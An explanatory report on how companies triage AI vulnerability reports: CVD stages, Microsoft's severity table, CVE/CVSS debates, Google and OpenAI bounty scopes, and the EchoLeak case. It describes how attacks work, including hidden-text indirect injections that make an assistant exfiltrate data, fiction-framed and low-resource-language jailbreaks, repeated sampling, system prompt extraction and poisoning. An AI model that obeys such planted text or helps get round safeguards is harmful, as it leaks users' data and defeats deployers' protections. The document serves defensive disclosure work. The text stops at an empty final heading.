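# Triaging AI vulnerability reports: sorting, labelling and fixing prompt injection, jailbreaks and data leakage

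## What an AI vulnerability report is and the path it takes to a fix

An AI vulnerability report is a message telling a company that its AI product can cause harm in a way the company meant to prevent. Most reports concern language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text that answer requests in words. Increasingly, these programs also use other software to read mail, search files and run code. The reports come from security researchers, academics, customers and hobbyists. Someone at the company then triages each report, which means deciding whether it is valid, how serious it is, who should handle it and how soon.

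The reports covered here concern prompt injection, jailbreaks and data leakage. To show how these differ, we use the example of an invented assistant that a company's staff use to read their email, draft replies and look things up in shared files.

In a prompt injection, a model wrongly treats a piece of text as an instruction and follows it. Suppose an outsider sends an invoice with an instruction hidden in white text on a white background, directing the assistant to send the reader's latest contract to an outside address. An employee asks the assistant to summarize the invoice, and the assistant sends the contract. This is an indirect prompt injection because the attacker planted the text in material the assistant would read, rather than typing it into the assistant.

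A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, an employee asks the assistant for an email that would trick colleagues into giving up their passwords, and it refuses, but it complies when the employee presents the same request as part of a made-up story. A jailbreak that works across many different harmful requests is called a universal jailbreak.

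Data leakage is the exposure of private data through a model or the tools it controls. It can happen without an attack. For example, an employee might ask for a summary of the week's meetings and receive a paragraph about a colleague's sick leave, drawn from a mailbox the employee has no right to open.

The labels overlap. The invoice is a prompt injection by method and a data leak by result, and a triage team that records only one loses information it will need later. The label also determines where a report goes. Many companies treat a jailbreak as a content issue, meaning a complaint about what a model says, and handle it separately from breaches of someone's data or account. OpenAI's policy on public vulnerability identifiers (2025) covers technical security flaws and sends jailbreaks to other channels.

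### One report, stage by stage

The process for handling AI vulnerability reports is modelled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) in software security. A finder privately tells a product's maker about a flaw, and the maker gets time to repair it before the flaw is made public. *CVD in a Nutshell*, from Carnegie Mellon University's coordination centre, CERT/CC, adapts an international standard into a sequence that runs from discovery through validation, prioritisation and remediation to public awareness and deployment. CERT/CC also assigns the work to roles. In the invoice case, the finder and reporter is a freelance researcher, the vendor is the firm that sells the assistant, and the deployer is the company whose staff use it. A coordinator, usually a neutral body, can also receive reports, and is most useful when several vendors share a flaw.

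**Intake.** The researcher fills in the vendor's form, and an analyst at the vendor, or at a bug bounty platform that runs paid reporting programmes for vendors, decides whether the report is in scope under the programme's published rules. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in its *Vulnerability disclosure Toolkit*, recommends a secure web form that allows anonymous reports but has room for contact details, so that the triage team can ask questions. AI developers told Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), who propose a common report form in *FLARE-AI*, that they need the model, its version, the location and the access channel, because the same model may sit behind a website, a programming interface and another firm's product. Most of the forms surveyed in the paper asked only for the model's name or left the rest to free text.

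**Duplicates.** The analyst next looks for an earlier report of the same weakness. Comparing wording helps little, since two researchers will rarely phrase an injection alike. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (McHugh, 2026) proposes labelling attacks by what the attacker wants, such as the tool to be misused or the effect sought. An invoice and a calendar invitation that both make the assistant send a contract to an outsider would then carry the same label. The vendor may also have found the weakness first. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026), a speaker from the software firm Broadcom described organisations that find flaws internally and receive the same findings from outsiders months later.

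**Reproduction.** The analyst repeats the attack on the version the researcher named. If the contract does not leave the mailbox, the analyst asks for more evidence or closes the report. The UK's NCSC and AI Security Institute want programmes to make reports easy to reproduce, with unique report IDs and tools for copying and sharing a conversation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

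**Severity.** The vendor's security team rates how much damage the flaw could do, often using the company's own scale, such as Microsoft's. The researcher may dispute the rating but seldom decides it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) object that developers grade jailbreaks by rubrics that outsiders often cannot see, and that developers have a reputational reason to grade low. Both have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper has submitted jailbreaks and Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, but the conflict of interest they describe is clear.

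**Assignment.** A triage lead picks the team that will do the work. For the invoice, that team could be the engineers who control what the assistant may send, the group that runs the filters, or the outside lab that trained the model. A wrong guess delays the fix by days. At the same CVE forum, a speaker from NVIDIA said that finding the right product or engineering team becomes a bigger problem as the number of reports grows.

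**Fix and retest.** The chosen team makes a change, then both the vendor and the reporter check it. CERT/CC makes the reporter responsible for confirming the fix. For AI systems one check is not enough, because a problem fixed in one version of a model can return in the next. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) proposes that vendors keep the evidence from every accepted report and retest with it at intervals.

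**Disclosure.** The vendor and researcher agree on how much to publish and when. The researchers who got ChatGPT to repeat parts of its training data told OpenAI privately and waited the customary 90 days before publishing. If the vendor hosts the assistant, the deployer may not have to do anything; otherwise, it has to install an update. Jailbreak findings often go unpublished. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that the OpenAI and Anthropic bounty programmes for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons bind participants to confidentiality agreements, and that Anthropic's forbids disclosure without consent even after a fix.

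### Why these reports are harder than ordinary software bugs

Problems usually start when an analyst tries to reproduce the attack. A conventional bug will mostly behave the same way twice, given the same input on the same version. Language models normally choose each next word partly at random, so an attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next five. If it succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack with a 1% chance per attempt, which has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. By the same formula, an analyst would need roughly 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Two failed attempts are therefore almost no evidence for closing a report as "not reproducible", and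 an attacker with a script can make 300 attempts in an afternoon.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried this on Llama 2-7B, a real but old and small model. They sent it 50 harmful requests, 100 times each, with no jailbreak. A second model judged the answers for refusal, detail and persuasiveness, and found at least one successful answer for half of the requests. That rate is weak evidence about current products, but repeating a request raises the chance of at least one successful answer from them too.

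Turning off the random choice does not fully solve the problem. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) describes a rerun of 700 identical prompts with the model set to always take its most likely next word, in which 6.3% of responses still differed. Servers process prompts in batches, and the make-up of a batch slightly alters the rounding in the calculations. When two words are nearly tied, the rounding determines which one the model produces. In similar reruns, *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that between 1.0% and 4.3% of verdicts on whether the model had refused flipped. That share is small, but a flipped verdict can turn a borderline report from valid to invalid.

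Vendors host most consumer models themselves and can replace them without users noticing. Cattell and colleagues point out that outsiders may then be unable to reproduce a flaw. A new version may also have different weaknesses. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 small models from 25 mixtures of training data, varying only the random starting point within each mixture, and recorded how often each model failed to refuse each jailbreak prompt. When two models shared the same initial training run and differed only in the random seed of their safety training, their patterns of failure had a correlation of 0.984. The correlation fell to 0.811 when the initial run was repeated on the same data, and to 0.779 when the data changed too. These models had a billion parameters or fewer, far below commercial size. If the result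 carries over to commercial models, a list of jailbreaks that one version resists is weak evidence about a successor trained from scratch, even on identical data.

Engineers fixing ordinary software look for the faulty line of code, but in the invoice case there may be none. People usually compare prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, so that the database cannot run data as commands. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the NCSC, explains that this fix is not available for language models because a model receives instructions and data as a single run of text, from which it predicts the next piece. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully eliminated, and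 advises designers to limit what a model can do when it treats data as instructions.

Many different prompts can exploit the same weakness, because an attacker can reword an injection endlessly. A filter that blocks one known phrase will miss reworded versions. A vendor that retests only the prompt in the original report may therefore confirm a fix that stops little besides that prompt.

Finally, people disagree about whether a violation took place. Cattell and colleagues note that everyone expects a spam filter to miss some spam, so a report of one missed message is of little use, while a report of an easy way past the filter is valuable. Many cases fall between these two and need judgement. Automated judges also disagree, sometimes by a wide margin. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate a harmful request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic.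 A judge that looked only for stock phrases of refusal counted 96.0% of the attacks as successes, while a model that judged refusal, detail and persuasiveness counted 2.7%. When the researchers read the final answers of one target model, 31 of 50 had merely translated the request back into English. The same model judge was the more lenient one on another attack, which hides the request in layers of fiction. It counted 37.3% as successes, while a purpose-trained classifier counted none.

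### CVE and CVSS

CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is a public list that gives each known software vulnerability a unique identifier, so that people discussing a flaw know they mean the same one. It held about 327,000 records in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Authorised organisations, many of them vendors, assign the identifiers under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024). The rules define a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness that harms confidentiality, integrity or availability, and they advise separate identifiers for flaws that can be fixed independently. Assigners may not base their decision solely on the type of technology, including AI. Many AI flaws still get no identifier. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and generally will not reserve an identifier for a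 flaw on its own servers. A similar policy would exclude the invoice attack on a hosted assistant. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends using CVEs narrowly because all models are susceptible to jailbreaks, so an identifier for one model would not help anyone work out what to repair. NVIDIA allows a possible exception for models deliberately corrupted through their training data. The argument is sound for general weaknesses but less so for a specific, repeatable attack on one product, where a shared name would help.

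CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates severity on a scale from 0 to 10. It is owned by FIRST, a US-based non-profit association of security response teams. The US National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerability Metrics* classes version 3 scores from 0.1 to 3.9 as low, 4.0 to 6.9 as medium, 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 to 10.0 as critical. SecurityWeek quotes FIRST as saying that the score describes technical severity. Version 4.0 puts more weight on current threats and on the setting in which the software runs. CVSS can rate a leaked contract reasonably well because it scores loss of confidentiality. A jailbreak that produces dangerous advice but doesn't affect anyone's data is much harder to score.

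### What counts as a fix

The vendor in the invoice case has a choice of repairs, which differ in speed and in how far anyone can trust them.

A fix can change what the surrounding software allows. Engineers might require the employee's approval before the assistant sends anything outside the company, or disable the sending tool whenever the assistant is reading a stranger's email. David C recommends the principle behind the second option, which is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Such a rule holds however the attacker words the message, and engineers can test it like any other code. These restrictions make the assistant less convenient for staff, who bought it to send things for them.

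The vendor can instead update a classifier, a smaller model that labels requests or outputs as allowed or blocked. The team adds the reported attack and variations on it to the classifier's training examples. This change is comparatively contained because the main model stays the same, but the classifier may miss a new wording of the attack or block harmless mail (a false positive).

The developer can also retrain the main model to ignore instructions found in other people's text, or to refuse a kind of request. Retraining changes the behaviour itself and can improve every product built on the model. It is also the hardest repair to check, because it may alter answers unrelated to the report. David C says training reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

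Leaks through tools and most indirect injections should be fixed in software where possible. A jailbreak that only produces text involves no permission that the vendor could withdraw, so vendors rely mainly on classifiers and retraining. Some reports end without a repair because the vendor documents the weakness as a known limit or decides that a language model is unsuitable for the task.

### From vulnerability to flaw

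Much of what users report about AI is not a vulnerability in the CVE sense. For example, a hiring model can mark down one group of applicants without breaching anyone's account. The Software Engineering Institute's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) considered what would happen if flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. Cattell and colleagues went further in 2024, in a February draft, *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, and a later conference paper on Coordinated Flaw Disclosure. They defined a flaw as any unexpected model behaviour "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design".

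The definition depends on a written statement of intent and scope. Under the proposal, vendors therefore add a mission statement, measurable targets and a list of known problems they do not plan to solve within a year to the model card, a document describing what a model is for. A user submits sample inputs and the outputs that should not have appeared. The vendor checks whether the samples support the claim, then whether the behaviour is within scope and violates the stated intent. If the vendor rejects the report, the user can appeal to an independent panel, which may examine confidential data that the vendor will not show the user.

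A vendor could escape most reports by promising little. Cattell and colleagues describe one developer's card as too sparse for the process to work. They partly address this weakness with a "common use" clause, which brings a use into scope once enough people adopt it, even if the vendor didn't plan for it.

Later proposals kept the word "flaw" but tied it less closely to the model card. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025), Longpre and Appel called for standard flaw reports that include how often a bad output appears, and for a centre to pass them to every affected company. By 2026 Longpre and colleagues were defining a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. The CVE rules use nearly the same phrase but require the policy to be a security policy.

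## Microsoft's severity table for AI systems

The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which receives vulnerability reports about Microsoft's products, publishes the table, or "bug bar", that its analysts use to rate reports about AI. Microsoft sorts flaws by what an attacker could achieve with them and gives most one of four ratings: Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. MSRC prioritizes fixing Critical and Important flaws, and the rating also sets the reward. Under Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer version of its Copilot assistant, a complete report of a manipulated response earns $8,000 if the flaw is Critical, $4,000 if Important, $1,000 if Moderate and nothing if Low.

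Microsoft assigns its own severity ratings, which don't follow from the CVSS score. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24307* (2026) lists a data leak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version of Copilot, that Microsoft rated Critical although its CVSS score was 7.5, which is only High. The attack required nothing from the victim, which matters a great deal in Microsoft's table.

### From a list of threats to a table of consequences

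Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote the first version as a supplement to Microsoft's general bug bar, for engineers handling machine-learning flaws. It described nine threats, including data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from, and altered road signs that a self-driving car misreads, but it did not include prompt injection. It grouped attacks by technique, and its page now refers readers to MSRC's table for severity levels.

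MSRC announced the table in August 2023 in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which introduced categories for manipulating a single response, manipulating a model during training, and inferring private information from a model's answers. To count as "command injection", planted text had to change the model's behaviour substantially. Making the model perform a completely different task qualified, but slipping irrelevant information into a prompt did not. If only the attacker saw the manipulated response, the report was out of scope. Microsoft gave a higher severity when other users saw the response or were affected by decisions based on it.

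The current table uses the term "prompt injection" and sets a stricter test: the unintended output must have a specific security impact. Microsoft (2025) explained in a post about its defences that all text given to a language model is meant to influence the output, so influence alone isn't a flaw. It counts an injection as a vulnerability when it has a security impact, for example when data reaches the attacker or the assistant does something the user did not intend. Microsoft took a similar position on jailbreaks in 2024, writing that they should have no severity of their own. A harmful answer shown to one person is a limited incident, while a jailbreak that sets off automated actions is more serious.

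### Prompt injection

An injection is Critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. It is Important if the same attack requires the user to click at least once. If the attacker can only influence what the model writes, the table lists the injection as a "content-related issue" and gives it no severity.

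The invoice attack is Critical if the assistant sends the contract as soon as the employee asks for a summary. If the assistant can only draft a message, and the employee must press a button to send it, the same hidden text would probably be rated Important. Microsoft uses this kind of approval step as a defence. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it.

The ratings in the table don't depend on how sophisticated an attack is. One line of white text gets the same rating as a chain of techniques that took months to develop if both have the same result. The bounty rules normally exclude attacks that need "extensive or unlikely user actions" and injections that affect only the attacker. The rules don't define which user actions are too extensive or unlikely, so an analyst has to decide.

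### Data leakage

MSRC handles many leaks without a special AI rule. For example, it treats copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from a badly configured storage account as ordinary information disclosure. The AI table has separate rows for attackers who learn something private by questioning the model. The rating in these rows depends on what the attacker learns and how sensitive the underlying data is.

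Microsoft defines four classes of data in its severity table for online services. "Highly Confidential" covers payment data, customer data and software tokens, which are credentials that programs use to log in. "Confidential" includes unpublished source code and business account data. "General" data is internal but less sensitive, such as postal codes not linked to a person. "Public" data is meant for everyone, such as open-source code. The AI table combines "Highly Confidential" and "Confidential" in all of these rows.

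| What the attacker does | Highly Confidential or Confidential | General | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference: finds out whether a record was in the training data | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Property inference: learns a sensitive fact about the training data as a whole | Moderate | Low | Low |
| Attribute inference: works out missing details of a training record | Important | Moderate | Low |
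| Training data reconstruction: recreates individual records | Important | Moderate | Low |
| Model stealing: copies the model's design or weights by questioning it | Critical | Important | Low |
| Input extraction: obtains what other users typed | Important | Low | Low |
| Prompt extraction: obtains the system prompt | Not in scope | Not in scope | Not in scope |

If a model was trained on a hospital's records, an attacker who already has a patient's record and confirms that it was in the training data learns that the person was a patient there. This attack is rated Moderate if the records are Confidential. Getting the model to supply a diagnosis from a patient's name and age reveals an attribute, which is rated Important. Recreating the whole record is also Important. If the hospital had already published the same records, all of these attacks would be rated Low.

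These rows apply only if the attacker can reach a "sufficient level of confidence/accuracy", and Microsoft doesn't publish a figure. In membership inference, if half of the candidate records were in the training data, random guessing is right half the time. An attack that is right 55% of the time therefore reveals very little about any one patient, while one that is right 99% of the time reveals a lot. The analyst has to decide whether an accuracy between those two is sufficient.

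The choice of row can also change the rating for the same loss. Suppose a stranger gets a shared model to reveal part of another customer's confidential prompt by questioning it. Under the input extraction row, this is Important, even though the victim did nothing. If the stranger obtains the same text through a planted email that needs no click, it is Critical under the injection row. The lower rating might be justified because questioning a model often produces fragments or guesses, but Microsoft's example of input extraction is a model that simply outputs another user's words. The choice can also affect the bounty, since the consumer Copilot program pays up to $12,000 for ordinary information disclosure and up to $8,000 for the inferential kind, although a report that qualifies for several awards gets the highest.

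Accidental leaks belong in the online services table. When an assistant tells an employee about a colleague's sick leave from a mailbox the employee can't open, the closest row is improper access control. In that row, the example of an Important flaw is an unprivileged user reaching data intended for a privileged one, and the example of a Critical flaw is missing access controls that expose another customer's sensitive data. A newer copy of the table from Microsoft restricts the term "cross-tenant" (from one customer's isolated space into another's) to server-side flaws that let an attacker reach any other customer, not just one predetermined customer.

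### Why a leaked system prompt does not count

A system prompt is the text a developer puts ahead of every conversation to tell the model how to behave. Researchers often get models to repeat it. In 2023 Microsoft listed this kind of leak as a vulnerability whose severity depended on how sensitive the prompt was. The current table puts it out of scope whatever the prompt contains, and the Copilot bounty doesn't normally pay for it.

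Microsoft gives no reason for the rule in its table, but the rule fits the rest of its approach. The system prompt belongs to the developer, so reading it does not expose another user's data or give the attacker control of an account. Microsoft also describes system prompts as a probabilistic defence, meaning they make an attack less likely to succeed but do not rule it out. A product is poorly protected if its safety depends on keeping the system prompt secret.

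Not every researcher accepts this. According to TecnetOne, a security vendor, the engineer John Russell publicly listed four Copilot flaws that Microsoft had dismissed as not meeting its criteria, including injections that exposed the system prompt. A leaked prompt can help an attacker by showing which tools an assistant has and what its developers told it to refuse. But the table rates consequences, so the researcher also needs to show what the attacker can do with that knowledge. A report is harder to classify when a developer has put a password in the prompt. The prompt extraction row excludes data of any class, so it would be sensible to handle the password as an exposed credential under the ordinary rules.

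### Content issues

Microsoft assesses content issues separately, under its principles for responsible AI, and classifies them as in or out of scope without giving them a severity. Researchers submit them through the same MSRC portal as other reports but choose "AI derived harm" as the security impact. Microsoft pays no bounty for them.

The reporter therefore does some of the sorting before an analyst sees the report. A security flaw can earn thousands of dollars and a content issue earns nothing, so reporters have a reason to describe borderline findings as security flaws. Analysts have to check the claimed impact as well as the attack.

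The separation makes sense, because the people who can judge whether an answer is dangerous or offensive often can't judge a breach of access controls. But it leaves the content team without published guidance on which reports to handle first. A jailbreak that produces a rude poem and one that produces usable instructions for making a poison can both be in scope, and neither has a rating. Microsoft's 2024 advice on jailbreaks is to look at who sees the output and whether it triggers any action, but this doesn't distinguish the two if each answer appears on one person's screen. Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have proposed scales for ranking jailbreaks.

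### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches a company's emails, files and chats to answer employees' questions. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When Copilot later used that email to answer a question, it followed the instructions and sent private data to the outsider. The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context at the time, including the chat history and any documents it had retrieved. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes the work of the team at the startup Aim Security that discovered the flaw.

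Aim found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to MSRC that month. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), which draws on an interview with Aim's cofounder Adir Gruss, gives the fullest account of what followed. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, then found further security problems around the flaw in May. The public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), shows that Microsoft reserved the identifier on April 9. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* dates the final patch to May. Aim waited for the complete fix before publishing its research on June 11. Microsoft published its advisory the same day, which according to Sophos was one day after Microsoft's monthly security updates.

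Goldman puts the time to fix at five months. If Microsoft did finish in May, the repair took closer to four months, and the rest was the wait for publication. Gruss called five months very high for a flaw of this kind, and said it took that long partly because the flaw was so new and Microsoft needed time to bring in the right teams and teach them about it. Some of the delay therefore came from assigning the work, before anyone could start on a repair.

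Microsoft rated EchoLeak Critical, as the table requires for an attack that takes another user's data without a click. Aim's team had first built two versions that used the same kind of email and could leak the same data, but one required the employee to click a link and the other required the employee to accept an invitation to a website. Because they needed the employee to act, both would have been rated Important under the current table.

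The "zero-click" attack still required the employee to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the attacker's email, and Aim designed the email to match many likely questions. Microsoft's CVSS entry nevertheless records no user interaction. Microsoft evidently doesn't count ordinary use of the assistant as interaction, which is reasonable, because a company that buys an assistant expects its staff to ask it questions.

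The CVSS scores were less consistent. Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 (Critical), and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (High). Both agreed that the attack was easy, worked over a network and caused a serious loss of confidentiality. Microsoft also judged that the damage spread beyond the flawed component and that the attacker could tamper with some data, but the database's analysts found neither. Two competent teams can rate the same leak differently because they draw the boundary around an AI assistant differently.

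Microsoft made the repair on its own servers. It told Goldman that it had updated its products and was adding further layers of defence, and that customers did not need to do anything, but it did not describe the changes. The CVE record lists Copilot as an exclusively hosted service. Microsoft gives flaws in such services identifiers for transparency, and says in its record for a later Copilot leak, *CVE-2026-42824*, that this is the entry's only purpose. Under OpenAI's narrower policy, a similar leak might not have appeared in the public list.

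Both Microsoft and Aim reported that the flaw had affected no customers. Ravia adds that no setting available to a company's administrators could have prevented the attack, so only Microsoft could have fixed the flaw between January and May.

In the post on its defences, published a month after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft prefers deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails, to probabilistic ones such as classifiers. When the researcher Johann Rehberger reported that prompt injection could make an assistant leak data through an image in its answer, Microsoft blocked that route deterministically and then blocked related ones, such as certain untrusted links. EchoLeak shows how hard it is to find every route. Aim got past Copilot's existing classifier for injected text, its filter that removed outside links from answers, and its restriction on where images could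 load from. Gruss thinks a lasting fix requires either added controls around each assistant or a new design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data.

### An injection that works one time in fifty

Suppose the invoice attack needs no click but succeeds in only 2% of attempts. The injection row covers what the attack "allows" an attacker to do and has no criterion for how often it works, so a literal reading makes the flaw Critical.

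However, Microsoft also has analysts consider ease of exploitation, according to the table's introduction. A post on changes to the Copilot bounty (Microsoft, 2025) connects severity to the company's Exploitability Index, which estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw. The bounty requires a vulnerability to be reproducible on the latest version of the product, but neither the table nor the bounty rules give a minimum success rate. The 2023 announcement did require an effect that occurred "consistently", but only for altered inputs that make a model give wrong outputs, such as a changed image that a classifier mislabels.

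At that rate, an analyst needs 149 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing the attack work at least once. Researchers submitting to the bounty are asked to include the ID of the conversation in which the attack worked, which could let an analyst examine the successful run without reproducing it.

A 2% success rate may be enough for an attacker. Emailing the invoice to 1,000 employees who each ask for a summary would produce about 20 leaked contracts. Critical is therefore the better rating when attempts take little effort and failures go unnoticed. A lower rating is easier to defend if the attacker gets only one try, or if each failure leaves a strange summary that would alert the victim. The analyst should record the success rate separately from the severity, because the engineers will need it to tell whether their fix has worked.

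### An injection that only misleads

In an example from Microsoft's post on detecting prompt abuse (2026), a company analyst asks an AI tool to summarize a news article. Someone has added an instruction to the end of the article's web address. The tool reads the full address and gives a summary that makes the article look highly negative. The tool sends no email and leaks no data. Microsoft notes that the analyst did nothing unsafe and that such a summary can still influence decisions within the company.

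Under the current table, this is a content issue with no severity. Under the 2023 rules it would have had a better claim to a rating, because the victim sees a response that someone else manipulated. The older principle still applies in the rows on poisoning. If an attacker corrupts the training data of a model that writes content for other users, the flaw is Critical. The same misleading sentence can therefore be Critical when it comes from poisoned training data but have no severity when it comes from a web address. Poisoning deserves a higher rating because it affects every user of the model and lasts until the developer retrains or replaces it, but it's harder to explain why the web address case should have none.

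Companies already use this kind of manipulation. Microsoft (2026), in a post on what it calls AI recommendation poisoning, reports finding more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count covers attempts and doesn't show how many recommendations changed. The post gives the invented example of a finance chief who asks an assistant to compare cloud suppliers before a large purchase and gets a strong recommendation for one of them. Although the problem has no severity rating, Microsoft has added protections in Copilot, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier.

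The table is hard to apply when people act on what an assistant writes. If hidden text makes an assistant change a supplier's bank details by itself, it has acted on the user's behalf, and the flaw is at least Important. If the hidden text makes the assistant give the wrong bank details in a summary, and an employee then types them into a payment form, the company loses the same money. The table doesn't settle whether the employee's typing is the "user interaction" of an Important flaw or an independent human decision that leaves only a content issue. An analyst who follows the wording closely will probably choose the content issue, since the assistant took no privileged action. That report should still go to the security team as well, with a note of the payment the flaw could redirect.

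## Which reports Google and OpenAI accept, and how reliably an attack must work

Google and OpenAI use scope rules to settle many disputes before anyone rates severity. Both companies reward reports of attacks that turn an AI product against its user, but exclude jailbreaks from their public programmes. OpenAI also requires an attack that hijacks a user's agent (a model that acts on the user's behalf) to work at least half the time.

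### Google's AI reward programme

Google started paying for reports about generative AI in 2023, under an existing programme for "abuse risks", meaning product features that people can misuse to cause unexpected damage. In October 2025 it opened a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program. *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) sets out a single set of rules and reward tables for security and abuse problems. One panel decides the rewards for both, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Under separate programmes, a researcher reporting the invoice attack would have had to guess whether Google would treat it as a security flaw or as abuse of a feature that worked as designed.

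TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* lists eight categories in Google's programme, labelled S1, S2 and A1 to A6. The most serious, S1, covers attacks that change a victim's account or data with a clear effect on security. Other categories cover data theft, attacks that help with phishing, and denial of service, which makes a product unavailable to its users. A report can earn up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses, depending on the category and the product's tier.

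When the program launched, SecurityWeek reported that prompt injections were out of scope, while TechRadar included them among the vulnerabilities covered. Each is right about one kind of prompt injection. Google's examples of qualifying bugs, as quoted in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, include two indirect injections that affect security. In one, a planted prompt makes Google Home unlock a door, and in the other, a prompt causes a summary of the victim's messages to be emailed to the attacker.

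Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which governed AI reports until the new programme replaced them, had already made this distinction. They accepted injections that the victim could not see and that changed the victim's account or assets. They excluded prohibited, misleading or false content that people produced in their own sessions, and gave jailbreaks as an example. A direct injection, which an attacker types into their own chat, would normally have been excluded because it has no other victim. If it extracted private records from the training data, the report would have qualified as a leak.

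Google's older rules were more generous than Microsoft's table in two ways. Google accepted a leaked system prompt if it contained sensitive information, whereas Microsoft never does. Google also accepted injections into tools whose answers people or systems use for decisions that directly affect the victim. It could reasonably have accepted the false bank details in a summary under that rule, though Microsoft's table would probably class them as a content issue.

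The older programme based rewards on impact and probability. A report rated high on both could earn $13,337, one with high impact and low probability earned $1,337, and one rated low on both earned only public credit. Probability depended on the obstacles the attacker faced, such as having to guess a victim's ID, and on the chance that the victim would notice. The listed factors did not include how often the attack worked on the model.

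### What changed at Google in 2026

Google still excluded jailbreaks from its programme in August 2026, when Barton-Cooper and Gleave counted Google DeepMind among the developers that do so. In November 2026, Google wrote in *Expanding Transparency* that it was receiving 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, and that the average report was three times as long, because researchers now use AI agents both to find flaws and to write them up. Google had already stopped accepting product reports in its separate open-source programme in October, after invalid AI-generated submissions overwhelmed the reviewers (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*).

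In response, Google will automatically publish reports from its main programme, the Google and Alphabet reward programme, if they are submitted from December 1, 2026 and earn $10,000 or more. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix, and researchers can stay anonymous and propose edits first. The announcement does not mention the AI programme, whose top rewards are well above $10,000. Published AI reports would give outsiders their first regular view of which AI attacks Google considers serious.

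The sums are still small by Google's standards. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* puts that year's payments under the AI programme at $350,000 and all AI-related payments at $890,000. An invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025 produced more than 70 reports and over $400,000 in rewards, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Inviting skilled people for a few days evidently yields many valuable reports without the flood of invalid ones.

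### OpenAI's two programmes

Under its earlier bounty rules, OpenAI directed reports of problems with model behaviour to a feedback form and paid nothing for them. On March 25, 2026, it opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for AI risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities but could cause real harm (OpenAI, 2026). The Security Bug Bounty continues alongside it.

At OpenAI, a separate team triages reports for each programme. If a web page hijacks a user's browsing agent, the report belongs with the safety team. If a user reaches data or features beyond their permissions, it belongs with the security team. Many reports could go to either, and the teams can pass a misfiled one to each other instead of rejecting it, depending on scope and who owns the affected system. Google uses one panel, which avoids the handover but requires people who can judge both kinds of flaw.

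The safety programme covers three groups of problems:

- **Agents.** These include hijacking by planted text, prohibited actions that an OpenAI agent performs on OpenAI's website at scale, and other actions with plausible and material harm. OpenAI also accepts risks involving MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools), provided the testing respects the terms of the tools' owners.
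- **OpenAI's own secrets.** An example is an answer that exposes proprietary information about how a model reasons.
- **Accounts and platform.** These are ways around bans, controls on automated use, and the signals OpenAI uses to decide whether to trust an account.

SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that OpenAI pays up to $7,500, with the top payment going to severe, consistently reproducible problems when the researcher also suggests a fix. The programme runs on Bugcrowd and restricts researchers to test accounts, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*.

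### The 50% rule

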